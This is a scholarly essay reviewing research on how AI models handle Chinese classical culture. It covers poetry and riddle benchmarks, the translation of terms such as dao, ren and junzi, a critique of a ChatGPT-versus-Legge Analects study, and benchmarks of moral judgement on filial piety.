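The best way to separate memory from understanding is to use material that a model is unlikely to have seen. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neo-Classic*, collected 1,406 poems in strict classical forms by 30 living poets, including one about a withdrawn job offer. They tested four models on these and on older poems, and the Chinese lead in naming authors disappeared:

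| Model | Authors of famous Tang poems | Authors of new poems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.0% | 32.0% |

The models chose from four authors, so guessing would give 25%. For the new poems, they first saw three examples of each poet's work. Human experts scored 65% on the same task. The two columns measure slightly different things, since a reader can remember who wrote a Tang poem but has to recognise an unknown student's style. Matching the two lines of a couplet is a fairer comparison because the task is the same for both sets of poems. All four models scored 9 to 16 points lower at matching lines from the new poems, and the Chinese models kept a small lead.

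The ranking changed again when the models had to put the eight shuffled lines of a new poem in order. With step-by-step guidance on rhyme and parallel lines, Gemini 3 Pro got 36% of the poems exactly right, DeepSeek-V3.2 16.5%, Qwen3-Max 13% and GPT-4o none, compared with 48% for human experts. Gemini did best here despite being the worst of the four at naming famous poets, so neither task can be used as a substitute for the other.

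*Reasoning or Memorization* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with *xiehouyu*, traditional two-part riddles. A speaker gives the first part, such as "Confucius moves house", and the listener supplies the second, "nothing but books". "Books" and "lose" are both pronounced *shu*, so the phrase also means "nothing but losing", and people say it about an unlucky gambler. The study compared rare riddles from a dictionary with 243 new ones written by linguistics students, and accessed the leading models in February and March 2026.

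Six leading Chinese models averaged 90.6% on the rare riddles but only 67.0% on the new ones. Native speakers scored 71.5% and 68.6%, so the Chinese models were about as good as people at working out a new riddle and far better at recalling an obscure one. The English-centred models scored only 5.1 points lower on the new riddles than on the rare ones, on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92.6% of the new riddles right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 83.9%, both ahead of the best Chinese model, Doubao-Seed-2.0, at 81.8%. *Xiehouyu* are folk sayings rather than classics, but these results are good evidence that a model can recall less Chinese material and still interpret it better.

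### The newest models

None of these tests includes an American model released since mid-2026, so the current size of the gap in factual recall is unknown. The newest models with results are Chinese. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, tested six, including Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, on *bazi*, traditional fortune-telling based on the year, month, day and hour of birth. On 2,492 multiple-choice questions, the models scored 71% to 86% on the system's concepts and rules, but only 52% to 62% on interpreting particular birth charts.

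Li and Huang describe this as a gap between knowing rules and applying them, but the questions themselves could also explain it. Some chart questions ask what the source book says happened in a person's life, and there is no good reason to think a birth chart can reveal that. The models scored between 45% and 56% on those questions, and between 57% and 66% on chart questions that ask only for an interpretation under the rules. The answer key is also weak, because a DeepSeek model helped write and check the questions and the paper doesn't document a full review by human experts.

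## Dao, benevolence and the gentleman in translation

Translation tests understanding more directly than a quiz, because a translator has to decide what each word means in each line. Complaints about AI translations of Chinese philosophy often concern the terms *dao*, *wuwei*, *ren*, *li* and *junzi*. Human translators disagree about all five. Eno's (2015) translation for undergraduates, *The Analects of Confucius*, leaves *dao*, *ren*, *li* and *junzi* in Chinese because their meanings are so flexible and disputed.

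### Dao

The character 道 originally meant a road. It came to mean the right course to follow, a teaching that sets out that course, or a method for following it. Writers across early Chinese philosophy used the word, Confucians as much as Daoists.

In the *Daodejing*, Dao also names the source of everything. The speaker in chapter 25 describes something formless that existed before heaven and earth, then adds 吾不知其名，字之曰道: "I do not know its name; I style it Dao." In chapter 42, Dao gives birth to One, One to Two, Two to Three, and Three to all things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two main interpretations. For Heshang Gong, Dao is the source of a primal energy (*qi*), which divides into *yin* and *yang* and forms heaven and earth. For Wang Bi, Dao is what the existence of anything presupposes, much as the number two presupposes one, and is not a substance. The tenseless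 Chinese verbs could describe either an event or a permanent relation.

Each of the usual English versions loses something:

- "The Way" keeps the link between a road and right conduct. But "the" and the capital letter suggest a single named thing, which suits Heshang Gong better than Wang Bi.
- "Dao" (or "Tao") avoids taking sides, but it looks like an exotic technical term. A Chinese reader sees an ordinary word for a road.
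- The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines Tao as "an absolute entity which is the source of the universe". This is clear about the cosmology but leaves out conduct, and Wang Bi would have objected to "entity".

In the *Daodejing*, all things come from Dao, but it has no form or personality and issues no commands, so it is not God in the Christian sense. According to the encyclopedia's entry, a creator god with definite attributes doesn't seem to fit the text. But religious Daoists came to worship Laozi as Dao personified, so a chatbot would also be wrong to claim that no Daoist thinks of Dao as divine.

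The comparison with natural law is stronger, since Wang Bi saw regularities such as the seasons as evidence of principles that come from Dao. But people can depart from Dao, and often do, which isn't possible with a physical law such as gravity. In chapter 53 of the *Daodejing*, the great road is level, but people prefer the side tracks. In moral philosophy, "natural law" usually means a set of duties that reason can discover. The *Daodejing* describes a general way of living, with little resembling a list of duties, although the *Xiang'er* commentary later drew moral precepts from it.

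A personal "path" is probably the most misleading of the three comparisons. English speakers who talk about finding their own path usually mean a life that suits their desires. In the *Daodejing*, self-serving desire is the main cause of disorder, and the remedy is to have fewer desires.

In the *Analects*, *dao* has more to do with conduct and government than with the origin of the world. Eno defines it there as a teaching or formula that is the key to some field of action, such as an art, self-perfection or the transformation of society. Confucius says in *Wei Ling Gong* (15.29) that 人能弘道，非道弘人, roughly "people can broaden the Way; the Way does not broaden people." In Legge's translation, a man can enlarge "the principles which he follows". "Principles" makes the sentence easier to understand, but it suggests one person's beliefs, whereas Confucius probably meant a tradition that people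 share and hand on.

Legge's other choices in the same book show how hard *dao* is to translate. He renders it as "truth" in 15.32, "courses" in 15.40 and "rule" in 15.42, and a state that has *dao* is one where "good government" prevails. Each version suits its sentence, but an English reader would be unlikely to guess that Confucius was using the same word every time. Translating it as "way" throughout keeps the repetition visible but leaves the reader to work out what kind of way is meant.

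### Wuwei

*Wuwei* (無為) literally means "without doing". In chapter 37 of the *Daodejing*, Dao does nothing, yet leaves nothing undone (無為而無不為). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains *wuwei* as the opposite of action driven by selfish desire, so it doesn't mean sitting still. A ruler who practises it avoids wars of aggression, cruel punishments and heavy taxes.

"Nonaction" is the most literal translation of *wuwei* and the one most likely to suggest idleness. "Non-coercive action" captures the advice to rulers but not the point about desire, since an ambitious person may never coerce anybody. "Effortless action" suggests the ease of a practised musician but leaves out the moral side, because a skilled burglar also works with ease. The encyclopedia's entry rejects the idea of a *wuwei* way of stealing because someone free of such desires would not steal.

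*Wuwei* is a Confucian term as well as a Daoist one. In *Analects* 15.5, Confucius praises the legendary king Shun for governing by *wuwei*. In Legge's translation, Shun governs "without exertion" and does nothing but "gravely and reverently occupy his royal seat". The usual Confucian explanation is that a good ruler governs mostly by example. The *Daodejing*, by contrast, presents deliberate moral improvement as a symptom of decline. A chatbot that explained Shun's *wuwei* with the Daoist theory would therefore be applying a real meaning of the term to the wrong text.

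### Ren

In the *Analects*, Confucius defines *ren* (仁) differently for different people. His most famous definition, in 12.1, is 克己復禮為仁. The Chinese Text Project prints this beside Legge's translation, "To subdue one's self and return to propriety, is perfect virtue." In 12.2, *ren* includes treating everyone you meet like an important guest. In 12.3, Confucius tells a disciple that a person of *ren* is slow to speak, and in 12.22 he defines *ren* as 愛人, to love others. Eno observes that the disciples keep trying to get a precise definition from Confucius and that he avoids giving one.

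"Benevolence" fits the definition in 12.22, where Legge uses it, but fits 12.1 badly because it leaves out self-discipline and ritual. "Perfect virtue", Legge's choice in 12.1 to 12.3, is broad enough for all the definitions but doesn't refer to other people. "Humaneness" recalls the Chinese word for a human being (人), which is pronounced the same as 仁, but in modern English it mostly suggests an absence of cruelty.

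"Kindness" is too narrow a translation of *ren*, and the *Analects* has a different word for kindness. Asked about the statesman Zichan in Book 14, Confucius answers 惠人也, which Legge translates as "He was a kind man" in the text on Project Gutenberg. Confucius is much slower to credit anyone with *ren*. Earlier in the same book, he says that overcoming boasting, resentment and greed is difficult, but that he doesn't know whether it is *ren*. In 15.9, people of *ren* will give up their lives to preserve it. A kind person may have this resolve, but kindness doesn't require it.

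### Li

*Li* (禮) began as the ritual of the Zhou dynasty, which Confucius wanted to revive. According to Eno, it covers court ceremony, diplomatic protocol, religious rites, village festivals, everyday manners and even how people behave when alone. It is a different word from the *li* (理) that means "principle" in Wang Bi's commentary, though both are spelled the same way in English.

In 9.3, Confucius accepts one departure from *li* and rejects another. *Li* calls for a linen ceremonial cap, but people now wear silk because it is cheaper, and Confucius does the same. *Li* also calls for visitors to bow before they go up into the hall (拜下，禮也). People now bow after going up, but Confucius finds this arrogant and continues to bow below, against the majority.

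"Rites" would describe both customs well, but it makes *li* sound confined to temples and courts. "Propriety", Legge's usual word, extends to daily life, but modern readers may think of Victorian drawing rooms and miss the religious side. "Etiquette" makes *li* sound trivial. None of these words explains why Confucius would accept the change to the cap but not the change to the bow. The reason is that the bow expresses respect, which the cheaper cap doesn't diminish.

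### Junzi

A. C. Muller notes in *The Analects of Confucius* (1995), an online translation, that *junzi* (君子) originally meant the son of a prince. Confucius used it mainly for a person of good character, though it sometimes still meant a person of rank. Its usual opposite is the *xiaoren* (小人), or small person. In passage 15.21, the *junzi* looks to himself, and the small person looks to others (君子求諸己，小人求諸人).

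Legge's "superior man" keeps the contrast with the small person but sounds conceited, which a *junzi* should not be. The twentieth-century translators Arthur Waley and D. C. Lau chose "gentleman". This is a good match historically, because both words started as terms for people of good birth and later came to describe good conduct, but people now use "gentleman" for any man with nice manners. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont prefer "exemplary person", which makes the moral meaning plain but loses the word's original link to rank.

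### ChatGPT's *Analects* against Legge's

The most detailed study of how a chatbot translates these terms is *Diagnosing the Cultural Gap in Machine Translation of Classical Chinese* (2025), by Dong, Wu and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. They had ChatGPT translate the whole *Analects* and compared the result with Legge's translation. They concluded that ChatGPT conveys the main themes but dilutes the book's "cultural anchoring and ethical nuance". They don't name the version of ChatGPT or give the prompt, so nobody can tie the result to a particular model.

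They also asked Qwen for a translation, then left it out of the analysis. Qwen mixed Chinese terms with explanations in brackets, paraphrased in modern language and used several near-synonyms for the same concept, which would have interfered with the measurements. Leaving it out is understandable in a study based on counting words, but a careful teacher might well write "*ren* (humaneness)", and Dong and colleagues praise Legge for flexible wording. Without Qwen, the study also can't show whether a Chinese-made model would have done better.

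The two main results are a cosine similarity of 0.906, which is high, and a Jaccard similarity of 0.325, which is low. Jaccard similarity compares two vocabularies and ignores how often each word occurs:

Jaccard = words in both texts / words in either text

Cosine similarity takes frequency into account. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of word i in the two texts, then:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

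Suppose one translation consists of "master" ten times, "virtue" once and "superior" once. Another consists of "master" ten times, "benevolence" once and "gentleman" once. They share one of five distinct words, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/5, or 0.2. The cosine similarity is (10 × 10) / (√102 × √102), or about 0.98. The two translations have no philosophical term in common, but the cosine is close to 1 because both repeat "master".

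Something similar happened in the study by Dong and colleagues, which used weighted word counts (TF–IDF) that give extra weight to words appearing in only one of the texts. "Master" had a weight of 0.79 in Legge's version, and "Confucius" had a weight of 0.74 in ChatGPT's. The squares of all the weights in a text add up to 1, so "master" accounts for 62% of Legge's total and "Confucius" for 54% of ChatGPT's. Together, the two words must therefore supply at least three-quarters of the 0.906, so the score mostly reflects that both books are full of remarks by Confucius.

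This cosine measure doesn't account for word order, so "The son obeys the father" and "the father obeys the son" have a similarity of exactly 1. The high cosine therefore can't show that ChatGPT translates sentence meaning accurately, although Dong and colleagues interpret it that way.

The low Jaccard score is also hard to interpret. If the two vocabularies are about the same size, 0.325 means that roughly half the words in each version also occur in the other. That might be unusually low or normal for two people translating the same book 150 years apart. Dong and colleagues didn't make the obvious check, which was to compare Legge with Waley or Lau, but they do list their reliance on a single human translation as a limitation.

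### Seven topics against two

Dong and colleagues then used topic modelling, which sorts words into groups that tend to occur together. For each translation they chose the number of topics that gave the most coherent groups. Legge's version had two topics: social governance, with words such as "state" and "minister", and personal morality, with words such as "virtue" and "superior". ChatGPT's had seven, some of which overlapped or made little sense. Dong and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's weak grasp of the book's deeper meaning.

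The comparison has a serious flaw. Words common enough to dominate the topics were removed before the analysis, including "Confucius", "master" and "gentleman". ChatGPT translates *junzi*, the *Analects*' moral ideal, as "gentleman", while Legge uses "superior man", and "superior" was not removed. ChatGPT's translation was then found to have less coherent themes, but it had lost its main word for that ideal while Legge's had not.

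Dong and colleagues also divided ChatGPT's version into very short units, averaging about eight words each after filtering (7,395 words in 907 units), which gives a topic model little data. It isn't obvious that two is the right number of topics, since the *Analects* is a collection of about five hundred independent passages, and Eno writes that large parts of it still seem random after centuries of analysis.

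In Legge's translation, the highest-weighted keywords after "master" were "virtue" (0.16) and "superior" (0.14), while ChatGPT's after "Confucius" were "gentleman" (0.24) and "benevolence" (0.11). Dong and colleagues find ChatGPT's weights too even, but "gentleman" stands out more in ChatGPT's version than "superior" does in Legge's.

They also treat Legge's "virtue" as a sign of deep understanding and ChatGPT's "benevolence" as too general. But Legge uses "virtue" for two different Confucian terms, so his readers can't tell which one Confucius means. In Book 15, it translates *de* (德), moral character or power, in 15.4 and 15.13, and *ren* in 15.9 and 15.10. If ChatGPT consistently wrote "benevolence" for *ren*, its translation was less general than Legge's on this point.

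ChatGPT's concepts also formed a denser network with less distinct clusters, and its emotional language was milder than Legge's. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model tends to use safe words. This is plausible, but they didn't compare its tone with that of the Chinese. In Analects 15.2, Confucius describes what small people do in hardship with one verb, 濫, literally "overflow", which Legge translates as giving way to "unbridled license". A milder translation of that line could easily be closer to the original.

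### The disputed passages

The study is strongest in its short discussion of particular passages, where a reader can check ChatGPT's wording against both the Chinese text and Legge's translation.

| Passage | ChatGPT | Legge |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4, 君子所貴乎道者三 | "way" | "principles of conduct" |
| 12.5, 我獨亡 | "have none" | "have not" |
| 14.23, 君子上達 | "reach high positions" | progress is "upwards" |
| 15.39, 有教無類 | "no class distinction" | "no distinction of classes" |

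ChatGPT clearly mistranslates the line from 14.23 as "Gentlemen reach high positions, while petty people reach low positions." The Chinese has only "the *junzi* reaches up; the small person reaches down", with no mention of positions. Commentators have traditionally read it morally. Huang Kan, in the sixth century, took "up" to mean *ren* and righteousness and "down" to mean wealth and profit. ChatGPT's reading also conflicts with the rest of the book. In 15.2, when Confucius and his disciples have run out of food, he accepts that a *junzi* may have to endure want. Confucius himself would hardly count as a *junzi* if high office were the mark of one, since Eno relates that he travelled for about fifteen years without finding a ruler who would adopt his policies.

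This sense is wrong, and it is damaging because a reader would think that Confucius equated success with goodness. Dong and colleagues are right about the error, but I disagree with their claim that human translators avoid it by supplying the missing parts of the sentence. Legge supplied almost nothing, and his "upwards" is as open to interpretation as the Chinese.

In *Analects* 12.5, a disciple laments having no brothers. Dong and colleagues credit ChatGPT with recognising that 亡 means "not have" here. The character usually means "perish" or "flee", so a careless translator could write that the disciple is dying alone.

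The criticism of "way" in 8.4 is weaker. In this passage, a dying disciple lists the three things that a *junzi* values most in the *dao*: a dignified bearing, a sincere expression and proper speech. "Principles of conduct" explains the passage better, but "way" isn't wrong. Legge himself used it for a very similar phrase in Book 14, 君子道者三, which he translated as "The way of the superior man is threefold." He also translated *junzi* in 8.4 as "the man of high rank". ChatGPT wrongly used this social meaning in 14.23, but Legge may be right to use it in 8.4, because the speaker is addressing an official.

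ChatGPT translates *Analects* 15.39 as "Education should have no class distinction", which is nearly the same as Legge's "In teaching there should be no distinction of classes". Dong and colleagues object that the line is really about education narrowing moral differences between people, and that only nobles could get a good education at the time. Both objections would apply equally to Legge. The first has good support, since Zhu Xi took the line to mean that teaching can bring anyone back to goodness. But the more common reading, that a teacher should accept every kind of student, also has support in the *Analects*. In 7.7, Confucius says he never refused to teach anyone who brought even a bundle of dried meat as payment. The second objection confuses what Confucius recommended with what most teachers did.

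The paper also faults ChatGPT for translating 知 as "knowledge" in 樊遲問知, "Fan Chi asked about 知", where a human translator would choose "wisdom". Fan Chi asks this question twice, and the paper doesn't give a passage number. Legge writes "wisdom" in 6.22, which has the exact words the paper quotes, but "knowledge" in 12.22. Confucius's answer in 12.22 is 知人, "to know people", so "knowledge" preserves the play on words, although "wisdom" fits better with the explanation that follows, which is about appointing honest officials. ChatGPT's choice is therefore reasonable in 12.22 but weaker in 6.22.

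The last example is *junzi*, for which Dong and colleagues contrast ChatGPT's "gentleman" with Legge's "a man of complete virtue". Legge used that phrase in the first passage of the *Analects*, but Project Gutenberg's text has "superior man" in the second, and he used "superior man" throughout Book 15. "Complete virtue" is also doubtful as a definition, because Confucius says in Book 14 that some *junzi* have lacked *ren*. Without an explanation, both "gentleman" and "superior man" oversimplify the term.

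One of the criticisms is well founded, and the others describe choices that respected human translators have also made. Dong and colleagues picked the passages to illustrate particular difficulties, so the list can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT went wrong across the other five hundred or so.

### What distance from Legge can prove

James Legge, a Scottish missionary, first published his translation of the *Analects* in Hong Kong in 1861. It was a great work of scholarship for its time. Lionel Giles, a later translator, called Legge's account of Confucius's life "an enormous advance" on earlier work but disagreed with him about Confucius's principles, in an introduction available on Project Gutenberg. The Chinese scholar Gu Hongming was dissatisfied with Legge's version and published his own English translation in 1898.

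Dong and colleagues sensibly call Legge's version a "culturally grounded reference" and not a perfect standard for each sentence. But they then treat fewer topics, stronger emotions and different keywords as signs that Legge understood the book and ChatGPT didn't. As with any comparison to a single reference translation, these measures show how closely ChatGPT's version resembles Legge's, but not how good it is.

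Distance from Legge's translation is also an unreliable measure of Western bias, because Legge was a Victorian missionary and a chatbot could move closer to his wording by becoming more Western. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on translating Chinese philosophy criticises stock equivalents such as "Heaven" for *tian* and "righteousness" for *yi* (義), because readers then reason with the European concepts attached to those words. Early Chinese thought ends up looking more religious than it was. Legge used both equivalents, and in 15.32 he translated *dao*, which the *junzi* seeks, as "truth".

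A better study would first compare several human translations to find out how much translators normally differ. It would name the model and the prompt, keep a Chinese-made model in the comparison, and have specialists judge passages without knowing who or what had translated them. It might still find that ChatGPT loses nuance when translating *ren* and *junzi*, but it could show how often this happens and whether human translators do it less.

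### Chinese models and official translations

Wan compared how ChatGPT-5, Google Translate and two Chinese-made models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and ERNIE Bot-5, translated twenty central Confucian concepts into English. Wan used another program to turn each translated sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. The average similarity was above 0.73 for every concept. Translations of terms with a clear reference varied less than those of abstract terms, and the biggest differences came from words with several meanings, culturally specific items and misread contexts.

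That figure is some evidence against a sharp divide between American and Chinese systems. If English training data made ChatGPT misinterpret Confucius while Chinese models interpreted him correctly, their translations of the central concepts would probably differ more clearly. The figure doesn't prove that the translations were good, since four systems can produce similar poor ones. It also isn't comparable with Dong and colleagues' 0.906, which came from counting words.

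Qin and Xing (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot with the official English translations in a Chinese reference work, *Key Concepts in Chinese Thought and Culture: Philosophy*. To guide translators, they selected typical cases and examined what the models can and can't do with philosophical terms. Their standard has a clear advantage over Legge because it is recent and comes from Chinese scholars. It is useful for anyone who has to follow official terminology, such as a translator at a Chinese publisher. But like any official standard, it measures whether a translation matches the approved wording rather than whether it is accurate, and selected cases can't establish how often either model fails.

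An older study covers Buddhist texts, which add another difficulty. Many Buddhist terms in Chinese are translations of Indian ones, so a familiar character can have a special meaning. In *Analects* 15.13, for example, 色 means physical beauty, while in Buddhist scriptures it often means "form", the material side of existence. A translator who knew only the Confucian meaning would misread the statement "form is emptiness" as being about physical beauty.

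Wei (2024), in *The Use of Large Language Models for Translating Buddhist Texts*, tested ChatGPT 4, ERNIE Bot 4 and Gemini Advanced on excerpts from three Buddhist texts of different kinds. Wei compared the results with human translations, checking whether the models chose the right meanings, handled classical grammar and long sentences, and avoided omitting or adding words. The models varied significantly, with different strengths and weaknesses. Wei's criteria are much better for finding mistranslations than counting the words shared with a human translation, because they direct attention to particular phrases. Developers have since replaced all three models several times, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

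### The *Daodejing*

None of these four studies tests a translation of the *Daodejing*. Dong and colleagues worked on Confucian material, as did Wan, while Wei worked on Buddhist texts and Qin and Xing on individual terms. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence that chatbots turn the Dao of the *Daodejing* into God or a personal path, though the complaint may be plausible. ChatGPT's translation of Dao as "way" in the *Analects* isn't evidence either, because the term is used differently there.

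The *Daodejing* would be harder to use as a test. Misha Tadd, who keeps a record of its translations, has counted more than 2,000 in all languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on translation, a philosophical poem like this can have many "best" versions. Comparing a model with any one of them would repeat the problem with Legge on a larger scale.

Direct questions would probably work better than a comparison of translations. A researcher could ask a model whether Dao gives commands, whether *wuwei* means doing nothing, or whether the *Daodejing* advises people to follow their own desires. Heshang Gong and Wang Bi disagree about a great deal, but "yes" would be the wrong answer to any of these questions on either commentator's reading. A harder question would be whether "One gives birth to Two" describes an event. A good answer would explain that it does in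 Heshang Gong's reading but not in Wang Bi's.

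## Filial piety and the duties of children

*Xiao* (孝), or filial piety, is the care, respect and other duties that children owe to their parents and ancestors. People ask chatbots whether to move home for an ageing parent, so a false account of *xiao* could affect how they treat their parents.

### What the classical texts require

Filial piety requires reverence as well as material support. In *The Analects* 2.7, Confucius complains that people now call a son filial if he can provide for his parents, and points out that people also look after dogs and horses. The *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short dialogue between Confucius and his disciple Zengzi that probably dates from the third century BCE, lists five duties: reverence in daily conduct, giving pleasure when providing for parents, anxiety when they are ill and, after they die, grief in mourning and solemnity in sacrifice.

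The texts are less clear about obedience. When a nobleman asks about *xiao* in *Analects* 2.5, Confucius answers "Never disobey." He then explains to a disciple that he meant serving, burying and sacrificing to parents according to *li*, or ritual. In 4.18, he allows a child to remonstrate with parents, but gently. If they ignore the advice, what the child should do next depends on how 不違 is translated. In Legge's translation, the son becomes more reverent but "does not abandon his purpose", so he can keep trying. In D. C. Lau's, he stays reverent and does not disobey, so he yields to his parents.

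Chapter 15 of the *Classic*, which the Chinese Text Project titles *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, is much firmer. Zengzi asks whether following a father's orders counts as filial piety. Confucius, appalled by the question, replies that a father whose son will argue with him does not fall into wrongdoing, so a son must argue when his father is about to do wrong. The *Zi Dao* chapter of the *Xunzi*, another early Confucian book on the Chinese Text Project, ranks doing what is right above following one's father. It gives three cases in which a filial son disobeys: when obeying would endanger his parents, disgrace them or require him to behave like an animal.

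*Analects* 13.18 is harder for modern readers to accept. In the translation at *論語 Lun Yu, the Analects of Confucius*, the Duke of She praises a man who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that in his community, upright fathers and sons conceal each other's offences. His answer is compatible with chapter 15 of the *Classic*, because a son could try to stop the theft and refuse to take part, but still not report his father. But it conflicts with the idea that a witness owes everyone the same honesty, and critics of Confucian ethics have long blamed the passage for encouraging nepotism.

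### Gratitude, love and loyalty

*Xiao* overlaps with gratitude. In *Analects* 17.21, Confucius defends three years of mourning partly on the ground that children spend their first three years in their parents' arms. But *xiao* depends much less than gratitude usually does on how well the parents behaved. Confucians have traditionally held up King Shun as a model son, although in the *Mencius* his father tries to kill him.

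Filial piety also involves more than love of family. In the *Classic*'s chapter on lower officers (Chinese Text Project), a son owes love to his mother, reverence to his ruler and both to his father. A son who serves his ruler with filial piety is loyal. According to Schlager Group's *Canon of Filial Piety*, the *Classic* showed how a person could be faithful to both family and state, which helps explain why emperors and officials admired it so much.

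This political use made *xiao* a target for twentieth-century reformers. In 1917 the scholar Wu Yu argued that the traditional family system was the basis of despotism. In 1926 the writer Lu Xun attacked a popular tale of filial devotion in which a poor man prepares to bury his small son alive so that his mother will have enough to eat.

The Chinese government is encouraging filial piety again, partly because it relies on families to look after old people at home. Hsu (2025), in a thesis on young Chinese adults' willingness to provide this care, notes that it remains unclear whether they support the policy. Under China's Civil Code, parents who cannot work or are in financial difficulty can claim support from their adult children, but the children are not required to move home.

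### Two opposite misreadings

A model could misrepresent *xiao* as blind obedience, or reduce the duty to personal choice and "setting boundaries". Suppose a woman works as an engineer in Toronto. Her widowed father in Chengdu has had a stroke, needs help every day, and asks her to quit her job and come home. The following answers are constructed examples.

> "Filial piety means obeying your parents. Your father has asked you to return, so you must."

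The conclusion may be right by traditional standards, but the reason is wrong. Suppose the father, not wanting to be a burden, tells her to stay in Toronto. If *xiao* were obedience, she could stay with a clear conscience, even though he would need just as much help.

> "True filial piety means living your own life well. Set clear boundaries, and don't let guilt make the decision for you."

This is reasonable advice for someone whose parents are manipulating her, but it is a false description of *xiao*. By this definition, she could leave her father without care and still be a filial daughter, as long as her own life went well.

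The second answer has some classical support. Zengzi lists "making our names famous" among the filial duties he has learned, and the *Classic* explains elsewhere that a child's good name brings honour to the parents. A successful career can be part of *xiao* because it honours the parents, but it does not replace looking after them.

A faithful description would explain to her that the tradition requires both care and reverence, and that she may disagree with her father respectfully. It would mention *Analects* 4.19, where Confucius advises a son not to travel far while his parents are alive or, if he does, to have a fixed destination. It would also explain that the texts do not cover hired nurses or video calls and mostly address sons, so applying them to a daughter with a career is already a modern revision. It would add that Chinese families today disagree about whether a child must provide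 the care in person.

This doesn't mean the model has to recommend that she go home. It could explain that most traditional readings give her a strong duty to make sure her father is looked after, that her relatives may expect her to return, and that the decision is hers. It should avoid saying "True filial piety means living your own life well", because that presents a recommendation as a definition, and a reader who doesn't know the tradition would have no way to notice.

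### CMoralEval

*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) is the largest Chinese test of models' moral judgement. It is based on 833 episodes of a state television programme about moral problems and 229 examples of moral failings from newspapers and academic papers. It has 14,964 explicit scenarios, in which one option is plainly wrong, and 15,424 dilemmas, in which the wrong option comes with a tempting excuse. ChatGPT 3.5 helped write the scenes and options, and students and experts checked them.

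Of the 30,388 items, 3,688 (12%) concern family morality. They come from only 922 templates, each with four versions in which the model answers as the person involved or as an onlooker and picks the most or the least appropriate option. The family category also covers marriage, gender equality, thrift and relations with neighbours. The paper's sample family item, in which a retired chef can either teach her family traditional cooking or not bother, has little to do with filial piety.

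The CMoralEval benchmark uses five principles to define a wrong answer, and filial piety is one of them. It reports results by category rather than by principle, so filial piety has no separate score. Its definition of filial piety includes "loyalty to the ruler and love for the country". The link between filial piety and loyalty to the ruler has a basis in the *Classic of Filial Piety*, but many modern Chinese readers would reject it.

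Yu and colleagues tested 26 open Chinese models, the largest with 34 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Yi-34B-Chat did best overall and was especially strong on family items. The researchers did not test ChatGPT or any other mainly English model, which they list as a limitation. All 26 models are now obsolete.

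A more lasting problem with the design is that every dilemma has exactly one correct answer, so the benchmark cannot represent a conflict between two real duties, such as the engineer's duties to her father and to her own children in Toronto. Some items may also be faulty. The paper's sample dilemma begins with the retired chef's cooking class and ends with someone threatening her over illegal hunting.

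### The same dilemma in several languages

Prompting in Chinese gave models no advantage on Chinese moral questions in *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), though it might have helped if English training data made them misjudge such questions. The study translated CMoralEval, whose answers Chinese annotators had set, into five other languages and ran it on 13 open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average score was highest in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

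The researchers also examined the reasoning of one model, the Chinese-made Qwen3.5-27B. In five of the six languages, including Chinese, its most common approach was utilitarian, judging an action by its overall consequences. This matters for *xiao* because a strict utilitarian gives a parent's welfare no more weight than a stranger's. Because Qwen is Chinese, the result cannot show a fault peculiar to American models. Another model classified the reasoning, and humans checked 40 examples of its work in English and Hindi but none in Chinese.

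*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three models could apply a moral rule chosen by the user. Each model was given four dilemmas with instructions such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality. GPT-4 reached the answer the rule required 93.3% of the time in English but 69.9% in Chinese. For Llama 2 the figures were 78.0% and 60.6%. A user who asked one of these models in Chinese to reason by Confucian standards might therefore have got a worse answer than in English. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the gap came from cultural bias or from the models' weaker Chinese. None of the dilemmas was about caring for a parent.

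Other evidence about prompt language is mixed. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) re-examined Lu, Song and Zhang's finding that Chinese prompts make answers more interdependent. It used eight newer models and 30 to 60 items per experiment, and concluded that the effect was fragile.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines a situation closer to that of the sheep thief's son in *Analects* 13.18. People's judgements shifted a lot when someone broke a law for a parent instead of a stranger, while many models' judgements shifted less or inconsistently. Such models might be worse than people at applying the passage, although they could still explain it correctly.

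### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

There is little direct evidence on recent models, and most of it concerns their advice rather than their understanding of *xiao*. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the one closest to the engineer's, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, and the parents say they will be fine, but the child can see that they are struggling.

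Two other models rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). When prompts named no country, the average across all ten dilemmas was 4.23 in English and 3.95 in Chinese. When the user added "I am from China", it fell to 3.50 in each language. The models thus adapted more to a stated nationality than to the language alone. Each Chinese average covers only 30 answers. The paper's results for single dilemmas combine all ten countries in the study, so they don't show how the models advised Chinese users on the eldest child's dilemma.

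The study's comparison with Chinese public opinion is unreliable for this dilemma. It measures obedience with question 31 of the World Values Survey, an international poll, but in the 2017–2022 questionnaire that question is about whether men make better business executives than women. Question 38, about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, would have been a much better choice.

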